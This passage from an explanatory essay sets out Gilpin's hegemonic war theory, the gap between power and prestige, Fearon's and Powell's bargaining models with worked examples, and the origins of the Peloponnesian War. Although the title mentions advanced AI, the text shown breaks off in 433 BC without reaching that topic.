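# Hegemonic war theory: mismatch between power and prestige, from Athens to advanced AI

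## What hegemonic war means, and how power differs from prestige

Hegemonic war theory is an explanation in international relations of why the largest wars happen. A hegemonic war decides which state or states lead an international system and set its rules. According to the theory, such wars happen because some states gain strength faster than others, while borders, treaties and the accepted ranking of states stay roughly as the last great war left them. This mismatch leads to a new war, which brings the ranking and rules back into line with strength. The American political scientist Robert Gilpin gave the theory its best-known modern form in his book *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) and his essay *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988).

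Gilpin joined Princeton in 1962 and taught there for 36 years. His early studies, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *In Memoriam* (2018), dealt with scientists' role in policymaking and the effect of nuclear weapons on international relations. In his 1981 book, he claimed only to offer "a plausible account of how international political change occurs", drawn from historical experience, and left testing the theory to another book.

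Gilpin credited the theory's central idea, that the uneven growth of power drives relations among states, to Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta. He took the term "war of hegemony" from Raymond Aron, a French sociologist. He relied on E. H. Carr, a British diplomat turned scholar, and Ralph Hawtrey, a British economist, for his account of prestige.

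Writers in this field say that states want things, fear things and choose to fight. Gilpin used such language as shorthand. He wrote that, strictly speaking, only individuals and their coalitions have interests, and that a state's aims are mainly those of its ruling coalition.

### Who governs when there is no government

No authority stands above states in the way that a government stands above citizens. Scholars call this condition anarchy, and many of them conclude that nobody runs international politics: whatever order exists is a by-product of states balancing against one another. Ikenberry, in his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the 1981 book, identifies this as the point where Gilpin went his own way. For Gilpin strong states do rule, and they build the order that they rule, usually after a war. He set out the comparison with domestic politics in a table:

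| Inside a state | Among states |
|---|---|
| Government | The dominance of the great powers |
| Authority | The hierarchy of prestige |
| Property rights | The division of territory |
| Law | The rules of the system |
| The domestic economy | The international economy |

The dominant power is the state that leads the existing order. Gilpin quotes Carr's view that international government is simply government by whichever state supplies the power needed to govern. Gilpin thought leadership by one state was the most common arrangement until modern times. But two states can each control their own sphere, or three or more can hold one another in check, so the "dominant power" can in practice be a small group. Its control is always partial. Gilpin observed that if any state controlled a system completely, the system could not change.

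Territory functions among states roughly as property does within them. Whoever holds it gains rights over scarce resources, and the victors of great wars redistribute it. The rules of the system are the treaties, rights and customs that govern dealings among states, including diplomacy, the conduct of war, trade, and who controls what. In Europe the treaties that ended the great wars (Westphalia in 1648, Utrecht in 1713, Vienna in 1815, Versailles in 1919) served, in Gilpin's view, as the constitution of the state system. Before Westphalia, rulers had made bilateral treaties on a narrow range of subjects. At Westphalia, for the first time, all the major powers of a system met to settle religion, politics and borders together.

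Strong states write most of these rules, and in their own favour. Gilpin called an order legitimate when the major powers accept it, and said this kind of legitimacy has very little to do with justice. The last row of the table, the international economy, covers the division of labour among countries, the terms on which they trade and the monetary system they trade in. Gilpin thought states fought over these more and more as the modern world economy grew.

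### Power, and the reputation for it

Gilpin defined power as "the military, economic, and technological capabilities of states". This definition leaves out morale, the quality of leaders, chance circumstances, and what Carr called "power over opinion". Gilpin knew that these affect who wins, but he associated them more closely with prestige.

Some pages later, Gilpin also quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who defines power as the probability that someone will get their way despite resistance. This differs from defining power by capabilities, because a state with large capabilities can still fail to get its way. The theory requires the definition by capabilities, because its whole argument depends on a state's strength growing for years while its say in world affairs stays the same.

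Prestige is a state's reputation for power, especially military power. It consists of what other governments believe about the state's capabilities and its willingness to use them. A country with a hundred warships is powerful but has little prestige if nobody expects it to send them anywhere. A country that won a famous war forty years ago may still have prestige even though it has since let its fleet rust and has little power left. Together, these beliefs produce an accepted ranking of states, called the hierarchy of prestige.

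In ordinary speech, "prestige" suggests honour or glamour, and honour does feature in this literature. Vogler, in *Recognition and Prestige*, returns to Thucydides' story of the Melians, who chose honourable resistance against a far stronger Athens, which proved suicidal. Gilpin uses "prestige" in a less emotive sense, closer to that of the British theorist Martin Wight, whom Vogler quotes as saying that "prestige is the halo around power".

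Gilpin called prestige, rather than power, "the everyday currency of international relations" because, as Carr noted, a state whose strength others recognise can generally get what it wants without using that strength. Gilpin quotes a long passage explaining the logic from the 1952 edition of Hawtrey's *Economic Aspects of Sovereignty* (first published in 1930). If two governments in a dispute both know exactly how strong each side is, both can foresee how a war would end, so the weaker one yields without a fight. Hawtrey thought that if strength were exactly measurable, conflicts of prestige could always take the place of conflicts of force.

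Nobody can measure a country's power exactly. Its wealth is hard to count, and even an exact count of its forces would not show how well the soldiers fight, how able their commanders and officials are, or which side will be lucky. So governments judge one another partly by conduct. When one backs down, the others suspect some hidden weakness, because they assume a government knows its own condition better than any outsider can. The country then enters its next dispute with lower standing and may lose something material there. This helps explain why a government will sometimes run a large risk over a small concession. Hawtrey thought that only war could finally settle doubts about a country's reputation for military strength, and that a country will fight when it believes its diplomatic standing falls short of its real strength.

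*The Social Function of War*, a Spectator review of the first edition of Hawtrey's book, reported his belief that war had so far performed a real economic service by opening up neglected regions for development. Gilpin borrowed only Hawtrey's account of prestige, and concluded from it that one main function of a hegemonic war is to establish the ranking of states.

Gilpin considered two obvious counterexamples to the claim that prestige grows only through war. Japan and West Germany lost the Second World War and regained much of their standing by building strong economies. He replied that economic strength is a capability like any other, that both countries could have turned it into military strength, and that they prospered inside an order the United States defended by force. These are fair points, but in making them he concedes that a state can gain considerable prestige without fighting,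 at least when another state protects it.

It is harder to say how much of the ranking rests on fear. Gilpin wrote that weaker states also follow a leader because they prefer a known order to an unknown one, because they benefit from the security and trade the leader provides, and because their ruling groups often share its values. But he then wrote that the hierarchy rests "ultimately" on economic and military power. Ikenberry finds Gilpin ambiguous on this point and describes the opposing view of the political scientist David Lake, who observes that coercion is rare in world politics and argues that states mostly comply because they regard the leader's authority as legitimate. If Lake is right, a leading state could lose much of its relative strength and keep its followers, and a gap between power and ranking might last a long time without harm.

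Gilpin expected reputations to lag behind capabilities and later catch up. He called it disequilibrium when power has shifted but prestige, territory, rules and economic arrangements still reflect an older distribution. The rising power is the state whose capabilities are growing faster than the dominant power's.

### What sets a hegemonic war apart

Aron defined the "war of hegemony" while describing the First World War. Such a war, he wrote, stands out "less by its immediate causes or its explicit purposes than by its extent" and by what is at stake. It affects every political unit in the system. Hegemony need not be anyone's conscious motive, but it follows inevitably when one side wins. Aron added in a footnote that one could equally call these wars of equilibrium, from the defenders' side.

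Gilpin turned this into three marks of hegemonic war: scale, stakes and means. All the major states and most of the minor ones take part, with the dominant power or powers on one side and the challengers on the other. Whatever quarrel began the war, the belligerents end up fighting over who will lead the system. The struggle is therefore economic and ideological as well as political, and the winners often remake the losers. Gilpin's examples in his 1981 book range from Rome's levelling of Carthage to the American democratisation of Japan and West Germany. The means are nearly unlimited, constrained mainly by technology, resources and the fear of retaliation.

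Most wars are not hegemonic. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that wars occur because nothing exists to stop them. One government acts, another responds, and the exchange goes on until somebody chooses war or loses control of events. Gilpin agreed that most wars start this way, out of distrust and uncertainty, with no causal link to the structure of the international system. A hegemonic war can begin with the same kind of quarrel, and he noted that the First World War began as a seemingly minor affair. If the ranking of states is crumbling, such a crisis can draw in everyone and become a war over leadership, which does not happen when the ranking is secure. Gilpin therefore called the structure of the system a necessary but not sufficient cause of hegemonic war.

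Other scholars use other names for hegemonic war. Jack Levy, in *Theories of General War*, treats "global war", "world war" and "systemic war" as labels for the same basic phenomenon, and prefers "general war" because it carries the fewest conceptual assumptions.

In 1981 Gilpin counted two ancient wars as hegemonic: the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta, and the Second Punic War between Rome and Carthage. From the modern era he counted the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, Louis XIV's wars between 1667 and 1713, the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars of 1792–1814, and the two world wars. In a 1988 essay he named only three modern ones: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as a continuation of the same struggle. The omission of Louis XIV's wars fits his remark in that essay that European wars tended to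 be limited in scale for a century and a half after 1648.

With so few cases, adding or removing one war can change any pattern a historian finds. Another weakness of the lists is that Aron defined these wars partly by what victory would bring, and Gilpin described the modern ones as turning points "at least in retrospect". Someone who studies only wars chosen for their consequences will find that a great upheaval followed every time, and will miss the shifts of power that happened quietly.

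Carr cared about exactly those. His name for them was peaceful change, meaning an adjustment of ranking, territory or rules to new power relations without a major war, and he considered finding methods for it the fundamental problem of international politics. A fair test of the theory has to begin from shifts in power, including those that ended without a war, and put the same five questions to each:

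1. How did power shift? The answer should name the capabilities that grew, the state that gained them and the time it took.
2. What were the ranking and the rules? Someone had set them, usually after an earlier war, and they favoured someone.
3. How wide was the gap between power and ranking, and who perceived it? Governments act on their estimates of strength, which may be badly wrong.
4. Who moved? A rising power may press for change, or a dominant power may strike before it weakens further. Gilpin conceded that his theory cannot predict which of them will start the war.
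5. Did the outcome close the gap? Gilpin expected a hegemonic war to do so in the end, but he allowed that the belligerents may exhaust themselves and leave nobody able to reorder the system, or leave the prize to a state that stood outside the fight.

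## How a gap between power and prestige is supposed to lead to war

Gilpin took the machinery of his 1981 book from economics. The states in it weigh what a change in the system would bring them against what it would cost, much as a firm weighs an investment. He set out five assumptions, which run roughly like this:

1. An international system is stable if no state believes that trying to change it would pay.
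2. A state will try to change the system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs.
3. It will keep going, by expanding its territory, its political influence or its economic reach, until the next step would cost at least as much as it brings in.
4. Once expansion stops there, the cost of keeping things as they are tends to grow faster than the economy that has to pay for it.
5. If nobody resolves the resulting disequilibrium, the system will change, and a new equilibrium will reflect the new distribution of power.

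Gilpin did not think that governments actually make these calculations. He assumed only that they act as if they did, which is how economists treat buyers and sellers. The last item on the list is an odd assumption, since it is most of what the theory is meant to explain. It also predicts only that the system will change, not whether the change will come through war.

### From one settlement to the next

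The cycle starts from a settlement that the strongest states accept. Many governments may want something different, but they would lose more than they gained by trying to get it. The settlement is adjusted in small ways all the time, and Gilpin thought a system's stability depends largely on its capacity to make these adjustments. The Vienna settlement survived several limited conflicts this way, until the economic and political upheavals of the later nineteenth century broke it.

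Then growth becomes uneven. The dominant power's farms and factories run into diminishing returns, while its people and government get used to spending more. Its techniques also spread abroad. These were once mostly ways of organising states and armies, but are now increasingly ways of running factories and economies. A latecomer can copy techniques the leader had to invent, and it often has lower costs and better returns on new investment.

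Gilpin drew here on the British historian Arnold Toynbee, who noticed that large states at the edge of a civilisation tend to overtake the small, brilliant ones at its centre. Macedon and Rome overtook the Greek cities, and the kingdoms beyond the Alps overtook the Italian ones. The states at the centre kept one another small by fighting, which also left them too busy to unite against the newcomer.

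The dominant power's income has to cover consumption, investment and protection, and protection now takes a growing share because there are more capable rivals to guard against. Gilpin expected this to end in a severe fiscal crisis.

Meanwhile, the order made after the last war stays in place because the states that benefit from its rules maintain them. Prestige also lags behind power. Gilpin thought that states earn prestige mainly by using their power successfully, above all in war, so a state that has grown rich over forty years of peace has had few chances to earn it.

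Perceptions of power eventually start to catch up with actual strength. The dominant power finds that other states comply less often. The rising power asks for changes that reflect its new strength, and the two reach a stalemate over who will run the system. Gilpin allowed that they may settle the crisis peacefully, but wrote that war had been the principal mechanism of change throughout history. If they fight, the war and the peace conference make the ranking of states, territory and rules match strength again. But the new settlement doesn't stop states from growing at different rates, so the cycle restarts.

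### What the dominant power can do

Gilpin thought a dominant power could respond to this by either finding more resources or cutting the cost of its commitments.

Raising taxes is the obvious way to find resources, but it is dangerous. The French monarchy's attempt to pay for its rivalry with Britain helped to set off the Revolution. Governments therefore turn to inflation or try to shift the terms of trade in their favour, which also causes hardship and resistance in the long run. The best answer would be to use existing resources more efficiently. Imperial China did this for centuries, innovating fast enough to pay for its defence against successive invaders, whereas Rome's economy stagnated. However, efficiency usually requires new institutions, and people who benefit from the old ones resist.

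The first way to cut costs on Gilpin's list is preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. He reasoned that crushing the challenger removes the reason costs are rising. He thought this was the most attractive response to decline, and wrote that when the choice seemed to be between declining and fighting, "statesmen have most generally fought". A dominant power can also expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, as Rome did in its later phases, though it may end up with even more to defend.

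The remaining way to cut costs is retrenchment. A state can give up exposed positions, as the Byzantine Empire did with its western provinces, or bring in allies to share the burden. The Romans tried this with the Goths, who learned Roman military techniques and later used them against Rome. A state can also make concessions to the rising power. Gilpin regretted that the Munich agreement of 1938 had discredited appeasement, because it had sometimes worked, notably between Britain and the United States before the First World War. But he thought that declining powers seldom retrench voluntarily, because retreat lowers their prestige, which leads allies to seek better terms from the rising power and rivals to exploit the weakness.

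### What turns a rivalry into a general war

Gilpin named three conditions that generally precede hegemonic wars. One is a shortage of room to expand. While there is unclaimed land or a growing market, a rising state can gain more without taking it from anyone powerful. Carr attributed the relative peace of nineteenth-century Europe to constantly expanding territories and markets. Once states have taken up the space around them, one side's gain is increasingly another's loss. Gilpin noted that Marxists and realists agree on this point.

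Another condition is a great power's fear of decline. It comes to believe that its relative strength is slipping and that it had better settle matters while it still has the advantage. In his 1988 essay, Gilpin added that this belief need not be true. The decision depends on which way the government thinks the trend is going.

The last condition is that governments lose control of events. They start a war that they expect to be manageable, and passion and accident turn it into a different one. Gilpin quotes Tolstoy's view that the masses, rather than their leaders, move nations.

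This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which everyone's calculations of costs and benefits matter. Gilpin partly reconciled the two in 1988. He wrote that nations have consciously decided to go to war but have seldom, if ever, knowingly begun a hegemonic one, since no statesman would think the gains worth the eventual cost. The calculations in the five assumptions must therefore be about the smaller war that leaders thought they were starting. A theory of why the largest wars happen then has to explain both the decision to fight and the escalation, and Gilpin developed his explanation of the decision much further.

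### Two candidates for the first blow

Gilpin's 1981 book describes both rising and declining powers as starting wars. He quotes the historian Shepard Clough, who found that in every case he had reviewed, peoples with growing economic power attacked more advanced civilisations whose economies were declining. But Gilpin also writes that Sparta, the declining power, started the Peloponnesian War to crush Athens while it still could.

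Hawtrey describes a country that fights because its standing falls short of its strength, which most naturally fits a rising power. A dominant power that strikes early may have excellent standing, and fights instead to stop its relative decline. It is trying to limit its losses rather than to gain anything.

In 1988 Gilpin left open whether the rising or the dominant power starts the war, noting that it is often impossible to say who started a war and that historians seldom agree. This is reasonable as a point about blame but less satisfying as one about causes, because the two powers would start a war under different conditions. A rising power that expects to be even stronger in ten years has a good reason to wait, while a dominant power has no reason to hurry if it hasn't noticed its own decline.

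Gilpin also wrote that in both the Peloponnesian War and the First World War, each protagonist believed it had to fight while it still had the advantage. In a two-sided contest, at least one of them must have misjudged either the balance of power or how it was changing.

### Why the gap alone does not explain war

War is destructive, so two states would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory and influence fighting would produce, and keep their soldiers and money. The American political scientist Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation of war between calculating states must therefore show what stopped them from reaching such an agreement. He thought that many familiar explanations failed to do this. The usual account of preventive war, for example, explains why a declining state might want to fight, but not why the rising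 state could not prevent the war by offering concessions.

Gilpin's gap runs into the same problem. A stripped-down version of Fearon's model, with a number for prestige added, shows why:

- *p* is the rising power's real chance of winning a war. It stands for the distribution of power.
- *r* is the chance that the dominant power thinks it has. It stands for prestige.
- *q* is the rising power's share of the benefits in dispute (territory, trade, influence over the rules) under the existing order.

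The model assumes that the benefits add up to 1 and that governments can divide them at any point. Each side values its share in proportion to its size, so it is indifferent between a guaranteed half and a coin toss for the whole. The winner of a war takes everything. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, on the same scale as the benefits, and attacking first brings no advantage.

Suppose the victors of the last war left the rising power with *q* = 0.3, which matched its strength at the time. Since then, *p* has risen to 0.5. The rising power can now expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war and only 0.3 from peace, so it gains by fighting. This is what Gilpin describes as systemic disequilibrium.

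But the dominant power also expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it would rather let the rising power have any share below 0.6 than fight. The rising power would rather take any share above 0.4 than fight, so both prefer giving it a share between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If its share moved to 0.5, for example, each side would have 0.5 instead of 0.4. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which is the total that war would destroy, 0.1 for each side.

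A gap between power and the rules gives one state a reason to demand change and the other a reason to agree. Carr would have called the resulting deal peaceful change. The gap leads to war only if something keeps the two governments from reaching such a deal.

One assumption that may be wrong is that states can divide whatever they are disputing. Rank looks like an obvious exception, since two states cannot both come first. Fearon doubted that indivisible issues explain many wars, because governments can add money or concessions on some other matter, take turns, or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to hand out construction contracts. He also admitted that some of these solutions are politically absurd. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over who would sit on the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody proposed that the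 two candidates take turns.

The political scientist Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that even when a prize can't be divided, both sides prefer some agreement to fighting, and that the real difficulty is getting them to keep it. For instance, two states could toss a coin for first place, but the loser would still have an army and a strong temptation to ignore the result.

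### When prestige lags behind

Now suppose that the rising power's reputation has not caught up with its strength. Its real chance of winning is still 0.5, but the dominant power puts it at *r* = 0.35. The dominant power therefore calculates that war would bring the rising power only 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25, less than the 0.3 it already has. A threat to fight looks like a bluff, so the dominant power sees no need to concede anything. But the rising power knows that war would bring it 0.4.

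This example illustrates Hawtrey's case. With these costs, the rising power prefers war to the existing order once its real chance of winning, *p*, passes 0.4, but the dominant power sees the danger only once the reputed chance, *r*, passes 0.4. The dominant power therefore misses the danger while *p* is above 0.4 and *r* is still below it.

In this example, however, war comes from the dominant power's disbelief in the threat, even though a deal acceptable to both sides exists. The dominant power expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a war, so it would concede up to 0.45 if it took the threat seriously. Shares between 0.4 and 0.45 would therefore suit both sides despite its mistake about the odds. The mistake would eliminate the bargaining range only if *p* exceeded *r* by more than the combined costs of 0.2, and here the difference is 0.15.

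Fearon argued that a rising power cannot convince others of its strength just by stating it, because a weaker state would make the same claim. Governments know things about their own forces and determination that outsiders do not, and they can get a better deal by exaggerating. A government that wants others to believe it therefore has to do something that carries a real risk of war. Fearon concluded that a rising state may seek out a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. He added that a state in apparent decline may do the same, which means that Hawtrey's motive can apply to both rising and declining states.

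Fearon's version of the lag is narrower than Gilpin's. Two fully rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so a lag between rational governments has to come from something that only one of them knows. A country's population and steel output are public, so if the dominant power underrates a rival's growth in them, the cause is probably habit or wishful thinking, and the explanation becomes partly psychological. Gilpin seems to have accepted this, since he wrote in 1988 that his theory could not easily handle perceptions and that scholars had to combine it with others, such as those of cognitive psychology.

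Prestige also includes willingness to use force, which *r* leaves out. The dominant power might know that *p* is 0.5 but believe that the rising power's losses from war would be 0.25 rather than 0.1. It would then value the rising power's prospects in war at 0.25 and dismiss the threat, just as before.

Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) models this kind of doubt. Two states trade offers over a revision of the status quo, and either can attack instead of answering. Both know the odds of victory. If they also knew each other's costs of fighting, there would never be a war, because the satisfied state would offer the dissatisfied one just enough to keep it from attacking. When those costs are hidden, the satisfied state has to guess how much is enough. A larger offer makes war less likely but gives more away.

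Powell then solved a special case in which each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *d* is the size of the gap between *p* and *q*, the probability of war is *d* − *d*² for gaps up to one half and stays at 0.25 for wider gaps. When *q* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.5, the probability is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16.

The 16 per cent risk of war is an average over two situations. If the dominant power's cost of war is below 0.6, it offers nothing beyond the status quo, and the rising power attacks if its own cost is below 0.2, which has a 20 per cent chance. If the dominant power's cost is above 0.6, it offers more as its cost rises, and the risk of attack is between 20 per cent and zero, averaging 10 per cent. The first situation has a 60 per cent chance and the second a 40 per cent chance, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 per cent.

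Powell remarked that this result echoes Gilpin's explanation, and it is probably the theory's best formal support. It also contradicts two older schools of thought, one holding that an even balance of power is safest and the other that a large imbalance is. In Powell's model, a lopsided distribution of power is safe if the benefits are equally lopsided, and an even balance is dangerous if one side still holds most of the benefits.

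The 16 per cent figure means little because it assumes that costs could be as large as the whole prize. The finding that war is least likely when power and benefits match is more robust, since it holds under other assumptions about costs as long as neither side enjoys taking risks. However, the model has only two states, and their relative power does not change. Powell left the effects of shifting power to later work, which is a large omission when applying the model to Gilpin, whose theory is about such shifts.

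### When power is still shifting

In the next example, both governments judge the situation correctly. The rising power's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today, and both know it will rise permanently to 0.8 in the next period.

There are four periods, the present one and three later ones, each with benefits worth 1. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, at the odds that hold when the war starts, and each side pays the cost of 0.1 once. A war today would therefore fix the odds at 0.5. Both sides value later periods as much as the present. The dominant power is choosing between these prospects:

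| The dominant power's prospects | Now | Three later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Peace, on the best possible terms | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Once the rising power's chance of winning is 0.8, it can expect 3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.3 from a war over the last three periods, so it will not accept less than that in peace. The benefits in those periods add up to 3, which leaves at most 0.7 for the dominant power. The rising power can try to make up for this by handing over all of today's benefits, but they are worth only 1. The dominant power would then get at most 1.7 in total, and it does better by fighting.

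Both sides would do better to split the benefits evenly in all four periods, which would give each of them 2, than to fight, which gives each 1.9. The rising power would promise such a split today. But in the next period it would have a strong reason to break the promise, because the even split would bring it 1.5 over the remaining periods, while its new strength could bring it 2.3. No court could enforce the promise. Scholars call this a commitment problem, meaning that the side gaining power cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power later.

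Fearon's own version has an endless series of periods, with the rising power making the demands. The dominant power attacks in the first period if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising power's chances before and after the shift, *c* is the dominant power's cost of war, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much each side values the next period relative to the present one. The formula makes patient governments look rather dangerous. With δ at 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, a jump from 0.5 to 0.6 is already enough for war, since 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04 is well above 0.001. In the four-period example the same jump would be harmless. The difference is that an endless future weighs more than three periods do, and the rising power still has only one period in which to pay for it.

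Fearon concluded from this that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain. War can result even when the rising power is neither greedy nor hostile, provided it cannot commit itself now to restraint later.

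Fearon thought preventive motives mattered more in practice than the fear of an imminent attack. He quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. That is one historian's reading of a few wars in one region, and preventive motives are hard to separate from others. But Taylor's reading fits Gilpin's remark that statesmen facing decline have mostly chosen to fight.

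The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If the same rise is spread over three steps, the rising power's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.8. At the start of the second period, the dominant power could still expect 3 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1 from a war, so it can count on getting at least that much from then on. The rising power needs to give it only 0.8 today to match the 1.9 from fighting at once, and it has 1 to give. Similar bargains work in the later periods, so the rising power can avoid war at each step by making concessions.

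Powell found in 2006 that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. His examples included his own 1999 model of interstate bargaining and Fearon's. In both models, power shifts for reasons outside the bargaining, such as uneven economic growth, as Gilpin thought it did.

Powell's paper also covers disputes over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights. Conceding one makes the other side stronger, which leads to further demands. This makes Gilpin's worry about retrenchment more precise. Giving up a distant trading post may do a dominant power little harm, but ceding a strategic frontier can create a commitment problem where none existed.

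Another of Powell's mechanisms can cause war without any shift in power. A state may decide that paying for deterrence will cost more in the long run than one attempt to eliminate the threat. Gilpin's dominant power is an obvious candidate for this reasoning because its protection costs rise faster than its income.

### Which mechanism moves which state

The two examples help with the question that Gilpin left open. In the example where prestige lags, the rise is over and the dominant power has failed to notice. The rising power gains nothing by waiting unless its reputation improves by itself, so it has a reason to act. In the example where power is still shifting, only the dominant power has a reason to hurry. The rising power would be foolish to start a war, because fighting today is worth 1.9 to it, and it could give up everything today and still expect at least 2.3 later.

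The dominant power underrates its rival in Hawtrey's story, but in the preventive one it sees the rival's growth clearly or exaggerates it. Better information therefore does not always make war less likely. If *r* caught up with *p*, the dominant power would see the need for concessions, and Hawtrey's kind of war would become less likely. But it might also see where the trend was heading, which could make a preventive war more likely.

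Powell similarly argues that resolving uncertainty brought Britain closer to the Second World War. As the British government learned more about Hitler's aims, it became more confident that it was facing an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy.

Gilpin's cycle can include both stories, perhaps at different times. A state grows while its reputation lags, and it resents its treatment. Then other states notice its growth, and the dominant power starts to worry about the next twenty years. Anyone applying the theory to a real war has to say which story explains it. If the rising state was underrated, the archives should show that the dominant power dismissed its threats. If the dominant power feared its rival's growth, they should show that it was counting the rival's railways and ships with growing alarm.

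The commitment problem also suggests remedies that Gilpin did not discuss in these terms. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to limit or give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. He interprets a custom of classical European diplomacy in this way, by which states that gained territory were supposed to allow their rivals compensating gains. A dominant power could also remove its own reason for attacking now if it could commit itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, but it has the same trouble making that commitment believable as the rising power has in promising restraint.

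None of this predicts particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ended in war is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. That would count against reading Gilpin's cycle as deterministic. *Gilpin approaches War and Change (2014)* reads most of the 1981 book that way, and objects that its logic pointed to a hegemonic war between the United States and the Soviet Union that never happened. On the bargaining view, the absence of one war is weak evidence either way. A gap between power and the existing order can make war more likely without making it certain, and testing that claim takes many cases.

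## Athens and Sparta, 431 BC

The Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC) set Sparta and its allies against Athens and its empire. Gilpin drew his theory from this war, so it should be the easiest case for the theory to explain. Most of what we know about the war's origins comes from Thucydides, who lived through it. In *The Peloponnesian War*, he admits that he could not record speeches word for word. He gave each speaker what he thought the occasion demanded, keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had really said. These speeches provide much of the evidence for what the Spartans believed about Athens, and the theory's success here depends heavily on those beliefs.

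### Ships, silver and walls

According to Gilpin, wealth and power in Greece before the Persian invasion of 480 BC rested on farming and land armies, and no other city could challenge Sparta's army. Enslaved people called helots farmed the estates that supported Spartan citizens. Helots outnumbered free people by perhaps as much as ten to one, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Revisiting Thucydides’ Explanation of the Peloponnesian War* (2016).

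Athens had poor soil and more people than it could feed, so it traded for grain. When the Persians invaded, the Athenians abandoned their city and took to their ships. They later boasted of supplying nearly two-thirds of the 400 Greek ships at Salamis, the sea battle that turned the invasion back. Afterwards they led a league of Aegean cities against Persia. Over the years they took away most members' warships and collected money instead, which paid for the fleet that Athens used to keep its allies obedient.

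The tribute paid to Athens began at 460 talents of silver a year, according to a translator's note to Thucydides (a talent weighed about 26 kilograms). By 431 it averaged 600. Thucydides reports that Pericles, the leading Athenian politician, told the citizens they had 6,000 talents of coin in reserve. The reserve had once been 9,700, but they had spent some of it on public buildings and a siege. They had 13,000 heavy infantry, and 16,000 more men in garrisons and on guard at home. Pericles counted 300 seaworthy triremes, the oared warships of the period. The American historian Donald Kagan puts the whole fleet at 400 in a Yale lecture, *The Importance of the Peloponnesian War and Its Continuing Value* (2007).

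Athens's walls mattered as much as its ships. By about 457 the Athenians had built the Long Walls, which joined the city to its port about four and a half miles away. Greek armies were bad at taking walled cities, and Kagan says the Spartans never learned how. An invading army could burn the farms of Attica, the countryside around Athens, while the Athenians stayed behind their walls and ate imported grain. In about one generation, Sparta's army, the best in Greece, had lost its usual means of coercing Athens.

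### The peace of 446

Sparta had commanded the Greeks against Persia because it was the strongest of them. It took no tribute from its allies, but made sure friendly oligarchies governed them. After the Persians withdrew, Sparta turned back to its own affairs and Athens took over the war at sea.

The two cities fell out in the 460s. An earthquake wrecked Sparta, the helots revolted, and Athens sent 4,000 heavy infantry to help. The Spartans sent them home, fearing that men from a democracy would encourage the rebels. Soon afterwards Megara, a small city on the land route between the Peloponnese and Attica, left Sparta's alliance and joined Athens's, and a first war followed. For a few years Athens controlled Megara, most of the country to the north and the sea. Then it lost a large fleet in Egypt. In 446 its northern allies and Megara rebelled, and a Spartan army marched into Attica. The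 Spartan king talked with Pericles and led his army home without a battle.

The result was the Thirty Years' Peace, which allowed neutral cities to join either alliance. The two sides would submit disputes to arbitration, and each would keep what it held in the meantime. In Kagan's reading, the peace made Athens and Sparta equals, each with a sphere of influence that the other would leave alone.

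If he is right, the rules already reflected much of the shift in power. Athens had its empire, its revenue and a treaty that acknowledged both. It was the rising power, yet it wanted to keep the existing settlement, unlike the dissatisfied challenger in Gilpin's cycle. Its rank relative to Sparta was still unsettled. Sparta remained the traditional leader of the Greeks, and it was unclear whether it would treat Athens as an equal when they disagreed.

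Origins' *A Time For War*, a review of J. E. Lendon's history of the war's first ten years, describes Greek cities judging their own rank by both military strength and historical importance, which left plenty of room for dispute. Argos claimed the highest rank because of its standing in myth, according to a passage from Lendon quoted in *History, myth and self-destruction among the Greeks* (2021). Rank in this sense is broader than Gilpin's prestige, which is a reputation for power.

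Even the two cities' reputations for power were hard to compare, because Sparta was supreme on land and Athens at sea, so neither could easily test itself against the other. Lendon sees the fighting as a "war over rank". *What the wars between Athens and Sparta can teach us*, in The National, quotes him as saying that people had to weigh the shame of an invaded Attica against the shame of seaborne raids on Sparta's allies.

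### From Epidamnus to the ultimatum

The trouble started far from both cities, in Epidamnus, in what is now Albania, where a civil war broke out around 436. One side asked for help from Corcyra (modern Corfu), which had founded the town. Corcyra refused, so that side asked Corinth, which had founded Corcyra and hated it. Corinth sent a fleet and new settlers. Kagan finds no economic or strategic gain that would explain this, and accepts Thucydides' explanation that the Corcyraeans had for years insulted the Corinthians at festivals where a colony was supposed to show respect. So prestige mattered from the start, but it was the prestige of Corinth, a second-rank power, and it had little to do with anyone's growing strength.

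Corcyra offered arbitration, but Corinth refused. After losing a sea battle to Corcyra in 435, Corinth built and borrowed ships until it had 150 to Corcyra's 120. In September 433 both cities sent envoys to Athens.

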